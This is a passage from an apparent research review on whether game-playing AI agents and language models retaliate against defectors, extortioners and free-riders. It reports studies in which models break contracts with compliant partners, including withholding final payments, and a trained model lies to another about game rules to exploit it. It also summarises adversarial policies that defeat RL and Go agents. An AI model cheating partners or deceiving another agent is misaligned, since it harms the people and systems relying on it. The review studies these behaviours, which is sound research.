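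Trivedi and colleagues also labelled each scenario with its demands, such as defence or flexibility, and used the scores to estimate how well eight of the teams met each demand. The winner did well on defence but was the worst of the eight at the prisoner's dilemma. These estimates are more informative than a total score, but they are still based on scores, so they can't show why the winner did badly at the prisoner's dilemma.

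### Crossing unfamiliarity with harm

Both scenarios in the token game involve a stranger, who does harm in only one of them. To separate the effect of harm from the effect of unfamiliarity, an experimenter also needs harmful and harmless co-players whose behaviour is familiar, which makes four conditions in total.

The experimenter should measure retaliation and ordinary competence separately. Total reward is a poor measure of competence because a thief reduces it even when the victim plays perfectly. The share of wasted moves, such as walking into walls or pacing back and forth, would be a better measure. The numbers in this table are invented to show what two different agents might do.

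| Co-player | Confused agent: wasted moves | Confused agent: retaliation | No disposition: wasted moves | No disposition: retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Familiar, harmful | 6% | 60% | 5% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar, harmless | 35% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar, harmful | 36% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

The confused agent wastes about a third of its moves with strangers, whether or not they do harm. It retaliates against a familiar defector, with a contrast of 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, but its contrast with strangers is only 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The agent with no disposition to retaliate plays normally in all four conditions and has a contrast of zero with both familiar co-players and strangers.

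Many experiments compare only a familiar cooperator with an unfamiliar defector. Here, that comparison would give the confused agent a contrast of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, which looks like weak retaliation. Nearly all of that contrast would come from erratic behaviour that happened to hurt the unfamiliar opponent.

The design can also identify an agent that recognises only the kinds of defection it has met before. That agent would retaliate against the familiar defector and ignore the unfamiliar one, but it would waste few moves with either. An agent that attacks all strangers would retaliate often in both unfamiliar conditions, so the contrast between them would be close to zero. But an agent that never detects defection, or that always judges it would lose too much by retaliating, would look the same as one with no disposition to retaliate. Separating those explanations requires labelling defectors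 for the agent or changing how much it loses by retaliating.

A suitable harmless stranger should behave oddly while leaving everyone's opportunities roughly as they were. Agapiou and colleagues come close in their Territory games, where players claim walls by painting them. In some scenarios the stranger is an aggressive invader, and in others it does nothing. But a player that does nothing leaves its share of the walls unclaimed, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that this could lead its neighbours to fight. Re-pairing frozen pricing agents ("Pricing algorithms that seem to punish price cuts") is another way to introduce an unfamiliar partner that nobody has programmed to defect.

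### When defection is itself unfamiliar

A serious objection to this design is that an agent trained only among cooperators has never met a persistent defector, so every defector is unfamiliar to it. The two factors may therefore be impossible to separate completely.

One partial solution is to test the agent against a saved copy of a partner from early in its training. Its partners probably defected then, before they learned to cooperate. However, early partners are usually clumsy as well as uncooperative, and the agent may have forgotten how to deal with them.

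Another approach is to keep a partner's behaviour familiar but change its consequences. Suppose an agent's usual partner always harvests the same trees. The experimenter could change the rules so that each apple the partner picks there also destroys one of the agent's. But the agent might reasonably treat this loss as bad luck rather than defection, so a failure to retaliate would be hard to interpret.

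The experimenter could also look for a harmless stranger that produces network activity as unusual as the defector's. Bad play with such strangers is good evidence of confusion. Normal play shows that this amount of unfamiliarity isn't enough by itself to confuse the agent, but it doesn't rule out confusion that only defection causes. The kind of unfamiliarity also matters, since Gleave and colleagues' random opponents produced activity almost as unusual as their adversarial ones did and caused far less trouble.

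If defection is the only thing that confuses an agent, there is little difference between confusion and a missing disposition, because in both cases training has given the agent no useful response. The best remaining evidence is how the agent plays while the defector exploits it. It is probably confused if it starts walking into walls, but probably not if it keeps cooperating smoothly.

### Adding defectors to training

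Training the agent alongside defectors would make defection familiar. If the agent still didn't retaliate against those defectors, unfamiliarity would no longer be a good explanation.

Training against adversarial opponents seems to work, but narrowly. When Gleave and colleagues gave the runner extra training against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversarial blocker forgot how to play against the original one. Training against both mostly prevented this, although the original blocker's win rate still rose from just under half to 57%. The researchers also trained more adversarial blockers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversarial blocker had. They won by tripping the runner, though, so the extra training may have removed much of the confusion.

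Other attempts have been less successful. In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports retraining agents against three adversarial agents with fixed policies. The retrained agents never settled on a stable policy and got worse at their normal task. A new kind of defector may therefore still confuse an agent that has trained with other kinds, and the training may damage the cooperation the experimenter wanted to study.

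Any retaliation after this training may also be newly learned, so it wouldn't explain why the original agent didn't retaliate. Training language models to retaliate is meant to teach them that behavior ("Language models that keep cooperating with an exploiter").

Training a copy of the agent with many kinds of strange but harmless partners may be more informative, because the copy would get used to strangers without ever being rewarded for retaliating. If it then retaliated against a scripted defector that the original agent had tolerated, unfamiliarity had probably been suppressing a response the agent already had. If it played smoothly with the defector but still didn't retaliate, general confusion about strangers probably wasn't the reason. Training a second copy with defectors would then show whether the agent could learn to retaliate.

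## Language models that keep cooperating with an exploiter

A language model's training data probably includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a defector should be less strange to it than the fallen blocker was to the simulated runner. Experimenters can also question and instruct a language model, which they can't do with most of the agents discussed so far. Yet some language models keep cooperating with a partner that exploits them, and it is still hard to say why.

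Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open-weight models. Two were instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, and three were reasoning models, which also learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The instruction-tuned models showed little sign of retaliating, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance".

### Exploiters worth cooperating with

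Each model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's total score. Each model played 50 games against each of four programs, two extortionate and two generous.

These programs come from *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), an experiment with 60 people. Each program cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round. The strong extortioner defects in the first round and always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates 69% of the time if it also cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if it defected. The strong generous program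 cooperates in the first round, always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and sometimes cooperates after its partner defects.

Because the extortioner often rewards cooperation, retaliating against it is expensive. A model that cooperates in all 30 rounds earns about 55 points on average, while the extortioner earns about 113. If the model always defects, both earn 30. Full retaliation therefore takes 83 points from the extortioner but costs the model 25. Hilbe and colleagues note that cooperating in every round is the best reply to all four programs, and they treat withholding cooperation as a form of costly punishment. (A model that knows when the game ends can do slightly better by defecting in the last round.)

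A constant defector would have been a simpler test, since a player always gains by ceasing to cooperate with one. A model that keeps cooperating with an extortioner may just be following the prompt.

### Two measures of reciprocity

Jung and colleagues used two measures. The first is the gap between opponent types:

gap = cooperation rate with generous programs − cooperation rate with extortionate programs

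The second is the drop after exploitation:

drop = cooperation rate after mutual cooperation − cooperation rate after the model cooperated and its opponent defected

Since a player that doesn't cooperate must defect, the drop is a retaliation contrast, but one that doesn't match the histories it compares.

| Model | Type | Gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
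| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B with reminder | Reasoning | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reminder | Instruction-tuned | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The reasoning models averaged +0.29 for the gap and +0.49 for the drop, and the instruction-tuned models averaged −0.03 and −0.07. But the groups overlap. Gemma scored higher than Olmo on both measures, so the difference in averages comes mostly from Qwen and DeepSeek's high scores and Llama's low ones.

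People behaved more like the average reasoning model. Hilbe's participants cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with generous programs and 34.2% with extortionate ones, a gap of 33.5 percentage points. They played 60 rounds, though, without knowing the number in advance.

A player can score high on these measures and still earn few points in the game. Tit-for-tat would always cooperate with the strong generous program but would cooperate with the strong extortioner in only about two of 30 rounds. That would give it a gap of about 0.93 between these two opponents and a drop of 1, but it would earn only about 32 points against the extortioner. A player that knew the programs and wanted the most points would cooperate almost all the time with all four. It would earn about 55 points against the same extortioner and score close to zero on both measures.

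So forbearance could produce the scores that Jung and colleagues attribute to passive compliance. It seems unlikely that a small model worked out the extortioner's rule and decided that punishment wasn't worthwhile. Hilbe and colleagues point out that even people find extortion hard to detect, because no single move reveals it. But a general habit of cooperating would lead to the same moves, and these games can't distinguish the two.

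People often give up money to punish extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes games in which some of the extortioners were people. Their partners often defected, even though they would have earned more by cooperating fully. The extortioners didn't become more cooperative in response.

### What the reminder changed

Some of Qwen's written reasoning was short-sighted. In one example, it calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. This is correct for a single round but ignores what the partner will do in later rounds. Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that maximising each round's payoff may not lead to the highest total.

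Only two models, Qwen and Llama, received the reminder. The summary table misleadingly compares their results with group averages. The reasoning models' gap appears to rise from 0.29 to 0.80, but 0.29 is the average of three models and 0.80 is Qwen's alone, which started at 0.53. Llama appears to get worse, going from −0.03 to −0.10, but it started at −0.12.

Qwen's improvement is good evidence of a latent capability, since the reminder was one general sentence and can't have taught it a new strategy. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated more steadily with generous partners, but the reminder didn't bring out retaliation, because Qwen already retaliated without it. Its drop in cooperation after exploitation was 0.93 without the reminder, so it must have cooperated in at least 93% of rounds after mutual cooperation and at most 7% after being exploited. With the reminder, the drop was 0.91.

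Qwen also didn't act as the reminder implied it should. A player has to keep cooperating to get a high total against an extortioner, but Qwen's cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly in both conditions. Qwen may not have detected that the extortioner rewards cooperation, or it may have treated an unfair split as unacceptable, as many of Hilbe's participants seem to have done. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

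Llama's failure to improve is harder to interpret, because the reminder can help a model that thinks only about the current round but not one that has misread the history or has no disposition to retaliate. An explicit instruction to defect after being exploited would have better tested whether Llama could retaliate.

### Passive or confused?

The prompt shows the history as two lists, one of the model's own moves and one of its partner's. A model that tries to play tit-for-tat but mixes up the lists will copy its own last move instead of its partner's. If it starts by cooperating, it will cooperate forever. It will have a gap of zero and no tendency to cooperate less after being exploited, so an observer would mistake its error in attributing moves for passive compliance.

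Llama's drop of −0.28 means it was more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which is also strange for a merely passive model. It may have been trying to get its partner to cooperate again, or it may have misread who had done what. Jung and colleagues don't report any questions that would show whether the models understood the game.

Another of their tests makes it unlikely that the models understood nothing. The models played a single round with a stranger after seeing the stranger's recent moves and a public score, which ran from −5 for a consistent defector to +5 for a consistent cooperator. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For reasoning models, the difference was 53 points.

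The public score works much like a supplied defector label, and the instruction-tuned models evidently used it. But the test changed the incentives as well as the information. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting, whereas defecting against an extortioner for 30 rounds loses points. The result could therefore mean that the models struggle to interpret a long history, or that they retaliate only when doing so doesn't lose them points.

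Another difference is that reasoning models could write up to 60 lines before answering, while instruction-tuned models had to keep their reasoning under 100 words. Qwen3-8B can run with its extended reasoning switched off, so an experimenter could use it to test how much of the difference in behavior comes from the amount of reasoning, without changing models.

### Situations of the model's own making

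Both measures compare situations that the model's own play helped create. The generous programs, for example, defect only after their partner has defected. If a model defects and then goes back to cooperating, a generous program may defect in response to the model's earlier move, and the drop counts this as exploitation.

A hypothetical model that never reacts to its partner but varies from game to game shows how much this can distort the results. In half of its games with the strong extortioner, it cooperates with a probability of 90% in each round, and in the other half with a probability of 10%. The games where it usually cooperates supply about 99% of its rounds of mutual cooperation, but only about 80% of the rounds in which the extortioner exploits it. Its cooperation rate is therefore about 0.15 lower after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, even though it never retaliates.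 Gemma's drop was similar, at 0.14.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by writing the history instead of letting the model create it, and changing only the partner's last move.

Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against opponents that switched strategy mid-game. The models responded within a few rounds. They were also quick to retaliate in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, so passivity is not a general trait of language models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) likewise reports that cooperation varies between providers and between generations of models. Results from two instruction-tuned models of modest size therefore shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

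### Asking before interpreting

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) checked whether their models understood the game before interpreting how they played. They asked the models about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in one round, about the history, such as what a player did in round 5, and about running totals, such as how many times a player had cooperated. The models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5) are now very old, but the method would work just as well today.

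Fontana and colleagues asked these questions in every round of three 100-round games, and the models answered most kinds correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse at counting moves and points with an earlier version of the prompt, which listed the moves without running totals. Adding the totals almost eliminated these mistakes. A question about who did what in a given round would also show whether a model had mixed up the two lists.

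Correct answers don't guarantee that a model uses the same information when it chooses a move. Fontana and colleagues tested this more directly by having Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected, so that forbearance couldn't explain continued cooperation. Llama 2 learned to defect within about 5 to 10 rounds. When the prompt contained the full history, it soon started cooperating again, and after round 50 it cooperated in every round. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting until the end.

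The model, opponent and payoffs were the same in both versions. Llama 2 could therefore withdraw cooperation and tended to do so, but not when it was given a longer history. The researchers suggest that it preferred positive words and had trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. Someone who saw only the second half of the full-history games would have had no reason to suspect any of this and might well have called the model passive.

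The other two models behaved the same however much history they saw. In some models, a longer history reduces cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma without writing out their reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history and about 25% with 80 rounds. Gemma-3-12B, one of the two instruction-tuned models that Jung and colleagues tested, cooperated almost 100% of the time at every history length. Repeating the extortion games with a ten-round history would be an easy way to test whether the same problem affects Llama.

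Fontana and colleagues also varied how often the opponent defected. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with partners that cooperated 40% of the time or less, and its cooperation rose steeply once the partner's rate passed about 60%. A model that didn't register defection at all couldn't have produced this pattern. For models with accessible internals, researchers can also look for signs that they have recognised their opponent, as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does ("Reading a model's belief about its opponent").

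### Training a model to retaliate

If a model understands the game but still doesn't retaliate, an experimenter can train it to. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using a method called Advantage Alignment.

The advantage of a move is how much better the game went for a player after that move than it did, on average, in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it had a positive advantage for the agent that made it. Advantage Alignment also takes account of the partner's advantage, in a way that depends on how the agent has been doing:

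credit for a move = A + β·γ·B·(γ·A₁ + γ²·A₂ + …)

Here A is the agent's advantage from the move and B is the partner's. A₁ is the agent's advantage one round earlier, A₂ two rounds earlier, and so on. The weight β was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the discount factor γ was 0.9.

Suppose the agent did badly in the previous round (A₁ = −2) and now makes a move that hurts its partner (B = −3). Ignoring earlier rounds, the extra credit is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × 0.9 × (−2), or about +2.4, so training encourages the move. If the agent had done well in the previous round (A₁ = +2), the extra credit would be about −2.4, which would discourage the move.

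The trained model played much like tit-for-tat. Against a constant defector, it cooperated in the first round and then defected, and it cooperated with unconditional cooperators and with itself. Piche and colleagues never named the game and called the moves A and B, so the model couldn't recall advice about the prisoner's dilemma from the labels. Without the extra training term, the model learned to always defect. That model resists a constant defector, but its retaliation contrast is zero because it defects whatever the other player does.

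This result doesn't show that the original model could already retaliate. The extra term rewards an agent for hurting its partner after bad rounds, so the training could have created the behaviour from nothing. Savcı's retrained foragers posed the same problem, but Piche and colleagues also told the original model to play tit-for-tat, and it did so in the prisoner's dilemma. The model therefore had the capability before training, provided someone told it which strategy to follow, and training gave it the disposition to use that capability unprompted.

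The same instruction didn't produce robust cooperation in two harder games. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to keep. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, and the average reward is 27.5. If they are honest and give every coin to the player who values it more, the average is 50.

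Models trained to maximise the players' combined reward earned close to 50 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy models, which earned 50.6. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against greedy models, which earned 30.0. These models had learned to defend themselves, which the instruction alone had not been enough to achieve. Training may have created this ability, or a better prompt might have revealed it. Training a model only in the prisoner's dilemma and then testing it in Trust-and-Split would help distinguish these explanations, because the training couldn't have taught it the particular moves it needed in Trust-and-Split.

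Failing to train a model to retaliate isn't good evidence that it can't learn to, either. In Trust-and-Split, two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play. The researchers tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, and in all three runs it began producing malformed output. Someone who had tried only Olmo might have concluded that a model of this size couldn't learn to retaliate.

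Piche and colleagues also trained a model to exploit a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. The exploiter sometimes told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, so it should take fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of considering whether its partner was lying. It had enough information to detect the lie, so an obvious control would be to raise its reasoning effort. A new model trained in the same way against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate.

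### Stronger models and broken contracts

By August 2026, the leading models were much better at defending themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carry out catering contracts as either the customer or the supplier. Each contract ran for 11 weeks. The customer paid in odd-numbered weeks, and the supplier bought ingredients and delivered meals in even-numbered ones.

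The models played against programs. One, the exploiter, never paid or delivered anything. Another kept to the contract until the model broke it and then stopped. When the program broke the contract first, the models responded by breaking it too in 89.5% to 100% of games.

Only the customer results distinguish the models from a program that always tried to honour the contract. As customers, the three models scored between 89.5% and 100%, while the program scored 0%. As suppliers, all three models scored 100%, but so did the program, presumably because a supplier that never gets paid runs out of money for ingredients.

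The models also broke contracts with suppliers that were keeping to them, so these figures overstate how much the models retaliated. The last two columns give the retaliation contrast, which is the models' breach rate after a supplier's breach minus their breach rate with a compliant supplier, calculated by game in the first column and by week in the second.

| Customer | Breaks contract after supplier does | Breaks contract with compliant supplier | Contrast by game | Contrast by week |
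|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 27.2% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.2% | 44.4% | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 90.0% | 0.10 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.6-Sol stopped paying dishonest suppliers as soon as they failed to deliver. With honest suppliers, it typically withheld only the final payment, after it had received all the meals. Counting weeks captures this difference, whereas counting games makes the model seem barely to distinguish between honest and dishonest suppliers. The model clearly responds to a supplier's breach, but it also cheats when the supplier can no longer respond.

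Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to react. As a customer, it kept to the contract in 22% of the weeks after the supplier had broken it. As a supplier, it lost about $20 on average to customers that never paid. The program that always tried to honour the contract lost about $28, and GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing.

The models' own breaches did not become much rarer as the contracts got easier, which suggests that difficulty was not the cause. Ingredients could spoil, prices could rise and deliveries could fall short, so a supplier might be unable to do what it had promised. To test whether this explained the breaches, Sajja and colleagues varied the difficulty of the contracts. They calculated that a player who planned perfectly would have between a 55% and a 95% chance of fulfilling a contract, depending on its difficulty. They also varied the clauses for handling problems, such as allowing the supplier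 to substitute one dish for another or make up a shortfall later.

This is strong evidence against difficulty as the main cause, but incompetence may still explain some of the suppliers' breaches, since a contract that is easy for a perfect planner may be hard for a language model. When another model classified the reasoning behind the breaches, it judged 93.6% of the customers' breaches deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. It attributed the rest to poor planning or misreading the contract.

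Instructions affected the rate of breaches more than difficulty did. When told only to maximise their own profit, the models broke contracts with compliant partners in 16% to 90% of games. The rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when Sajja and colleagues told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. So the models were usually able to comply, and their breaches under the profit-only instruction mostly reflected their disposition.

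The contracts don't show how these models would treat an extortioner. A customer saves money by not paying a supplier that never delivers, so retaliating in this game requires no sacrifice. Games in which a player must give up some of its own payoff to punish a free-rider test that more directly ("Language models facing free-riders in groups").

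## Language models facing free-riders in groups

To retaliate well against a free-rider in a group, a language model must detect the free-riding, identify who is responsible, and judge whether responding is worth what it gives up. Researchers can test some of these skills separately by asking the model questions outside the game. Several models answer well but seem not to use the same skill during play.

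### Matching what the others give

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a public-goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players each get 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token it gives, while the group gains 0.6. Each player earns 32 if all four give everything, but if one gives nothing, it earns 44 and the others 24.

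Teo also used the strategy method, which economists developed for experiments with people. The experimenter states what the other players contribute and asks for a response, rather than waiting for their behaviour to vary. A prompt might say that the other three players each give 12 tokens. Teo asked about every even number from 0 to 20, twenty times each, and fitted a line to the answers. A slope of 0.5 means that the model gives 5 fewer tokens when the others' average falls by 10, which is a very simple way of withdrawing cooperation.

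The 1.5B model barely responded to others' contributions, with slopes of 0.12 to 0.23 depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its output. The 7B model's slopes were 0.25 to 0.34. The 32B model's were 0.47 to 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others' contributions.

In live play, the models no longer behaved like humans. Human contributions in this game fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.15 tokens per round for the 32B model. The model averages cover many settings, including models without instruction training, so they don't exactly describe the models that answered the strategy questions. Teo concludes that the models can respond to others' contributions but don't revise their expectations as the game goes on.

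That may be true, but the flat contributions are weak evidence for it, because every group consisted of four copies of the same model and nobody was told to free-ride. Suppose a model gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average from the previous round. If four copies start at 10 tokens, each gives 4 + 6 = 10 again, so contributions never fall even though every player is responding to the others. If they start at 8, contributions rise to 8.8 and then 9.3. Human groups are mixed, and members who give less than the rest tend to lower the others' contributions.

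A group with a scripted free-rider would be a better test. If one of the four agents always gives nothing, each of the other three sees an average contribution equal to two-thirds of what its fellow contributors give. In the example, their contributions would drop from 10 to 8, then to 7.2, and settle at about 6.7. A model that stayed at 10 would not be using the response it gave in the strategy method. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) has a suitable design, with one agent of a different type among three of the same type in a four-player game where agents choose between harvesting and cleaning.

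Live play also requires a model to predict what the others will give, because players contribute simultaneously. The strategy method provides this information. An experimenter could show the model the history of a game, ask for a prediction (Teo's prompts include such a question) and then ask for a contribution. If the model predicts that a persistent free-rider will start giving, it probably hasn't registered the free-riding. If it predicts correctly but contributes much more than it did in the strategy method for the same level of giving by others, it has a response to free-riding that it isn't using in live play.

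Neither version tests whether a model can identify which player is free-riding. The strategy questions describe three players who all give the same amount, so a model could answer them well without comparing individuals. Contributions of 20, 20 and 0 have the same average as 13, 13 and 14, but only the first group contains a free-rider.

### Punishing the generous

In another version of the game, players saw each other's contributions and could then assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target. This option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in human groups, but in Teo's main comparison it lowered them slightly at every model size.

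The table shows the change, along with the slope of punishment received against the target's contribution. A positive slope means players who gave more received more punishment.

| Model size | Change in final contribution | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5B | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3B | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
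| 14B | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the models mostly punished the players who contributed the most. Only the 32B model clearly targeted low contributors throughout the game. Teo warns that the slopes changed with model size and prompt wording, and treats them as a secondary finding that needs replication. The change in contributions isn't completely stable either. When the prompt called the punishment a fee, the 7B model's final contribution was 16.0 tokens, compared with 15.6 without punishment.

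The 32B model's punishment may even have been strong enough to deter free-riding. If the slope is measured in points, each token a player held back brought 0.25 extra points of punishment, which removed 0.75 tokens, more than the 0.6 gained by keeping the token. Contributions still didn't rise, possibly because none of the prompts Teo prints mentions punishment received, so a punished model may have had to infer the punishment from its lower earnings.

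Teo also reports a "retaliation correlation" between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. This was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every size, which Teo takes as a sign that the models don't compute retaliation from round to round. But the correlation measures revenge for being punished, not whether a model punishes free-riders, which is what retaliation means here. A model that punished every free-rider and never took revenge could easily score zero. The targeting slope is closer to the right measure.

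Even as a measure of revenge, the correlation is hard to interpret. The punishment was anonymous, so a vengeful model couldn't have known whom to retaliate against. The prompt for the punishment stage showed only that round's contributions, so the model had no sign that anyone had punished it. A model in that position would likely show a correlation near zero, however vengeful it was.

Parsing failures complicate all of these results. A program extracted numbers from the models' written answers and recorded a zero whenever it couldn't find a number, so some apparent decisions not to punish were unreadable answers. Teo treats the reported amounts of punishment as a lower bound and argues that the slopes and correlations are largely unaffected. But even random failures would flatten the slopes. If the program failed to read 30% of the answers, a true slope of −0.36 would appear as −0.25. Failures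 would distort the slope further if they were more common when a model punished a free-rider, perhaps because it then gave a longer explanation.

A retaliation contrast would be easy to measure here, since each decision to punish depends on one short prompt. The experimenter could change one player's contribution from 8 to 0 and count how many more punishment points that player receives, then move the zero to another player to check that the model isn't just punishing whoever is listed second.

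Other language models also get poor results from punishment. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and contributions collapsed most in the models that punished most. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. If their groups contributed steadily, there may have been nobody to punish, so the lack of punishment doesn't show that these two models were passive.

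Some models do use punishment effectively. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares what models know about well-known experimental effects with how they play, and describes a case where the two match. The model correctly predicted that punishment would raise contributions, used it in every run, and ended with higher contributions each time. After the initial punishment, the group kept contributing without being punished again.

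### A greedy newcomer

The best-known test of a free-rider in a group of language models uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

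To test how robust cooperation was, Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to settle into sustainable habits and then added a newcomer. All five were copies of GPT-4o, the most successful model in the study. They prompted the newcomer to want only to make money, not to care whether any fish were left, and to be willing to break the rules.

Averaged across the three scenarios, the share of runs that lasted the full 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 tons (or the equivalent in sheep or widgets). The results differed greatly between scenarios.

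| Scenario | Full-length runs, no newcomer | Full-length runs, newcomer | Months survived, no newcomer | Months survived, newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Pasture | 20% | 0% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Pollution | 40% | 0% | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The fishery survived every time, which could reflect either successful discipline or GPT-4o's very cautious fishing. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back, which Piatti and colleagues attribute to its conversations with the others. But without a newcomer, GPT-4o agents caught only about 5.9 tons each per month, so four of them would have left a newcomer about 26 tons to take without shrinking the fish stock.

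In the fishery, GPT-4o's average catch rose from 71 tons to 81 when the newcomer arrived, although the agents shared it less equally. The paper's table makes the catch appear to fall from 109 tons because its figures for the condition without a newcomer are GPT-4-turbo's.

The villagers couldn't fine or expel the newcomer. They could retaliate only by talking or by changing how much they fished. "Punishment" appears in the study only as a category of talk, and in ordinary runs, punishment and excuses together made up about 1% of what the agents said.

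Suppose the newcomer never listens and takes 30 tons a month for the remaining nine months, starting with a full lake. If the four villagers cut their catches to 5 tons each, the lake recovers every month, and each villager ends up with 45 tons and the newcomer with 270. If they keep taking 10 tons each, the group catches 70 tons, the lake recovers only to 60, and the next month's fishing empties it. Each villager then gets at most 20 tons and the newcomer at most 60. Refusing to cut back therefore punishes the newcomer severely, but each villager also catches at least 25 tons less. Cutting back is the better choice unless the threat of collapse would change the newcomer's behaviour.

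This newcomer was a language model that read what the others wrote, so it could change its behaviour in response. A scripted newcomer that took 30 tons whatever anyone said would show what the villagers do when talk fails. The villagers' prompt also told them that they cared about their village and its people, which the prompt in ordinary runs did not. That might have made them more protective of the lake or more patient with a neighbour, so a proper comparison would need runs with the same prompt and no newcomer.

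Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the ordinary fishery runs three times per model and got the same pattern of successes and failures. They didn't repeat the newcomer test, but they did place one GPT-4o-mini agent among four copies of a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini overfishes and ruins the lake within a month when it plays only with copies of itself. In the mixed groups, it took too much at first, then cut back after the others proposed a limit. With four copies of DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted all 12 months in every run. With four copies of GPT-4-turbo, it lasted 3.7 months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo had kept it going for 12.

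The stronger agents adjusted their catches only when the lake was in danger, and then they took less, making room for the overfisher as the villagers in the example would by cutting back to 5 tons. An agent that simply catches as much as it can without depleting the lake would do the same without considering retaliation, so this isn't clear evidence of forbearance.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a newer version of the game that adds the missing tools, letting agents penalise excessive catches, transfer resources or exile a member. How readily they sacrificed one another depended on how scarce the fish were and on a single sentence of framing, and they could become much less willing to exile anyone when they had resources in reserve. So these agents can remove a member when the game allows it, but in a famine they may do so just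 to have one fewer agent to feed. To show that exile is retaliation, an experimenter would have to compare how often the group exiles an overfisher with how often it exiles an equally expendable member that kept to the limit.

### Reasons for not punishing

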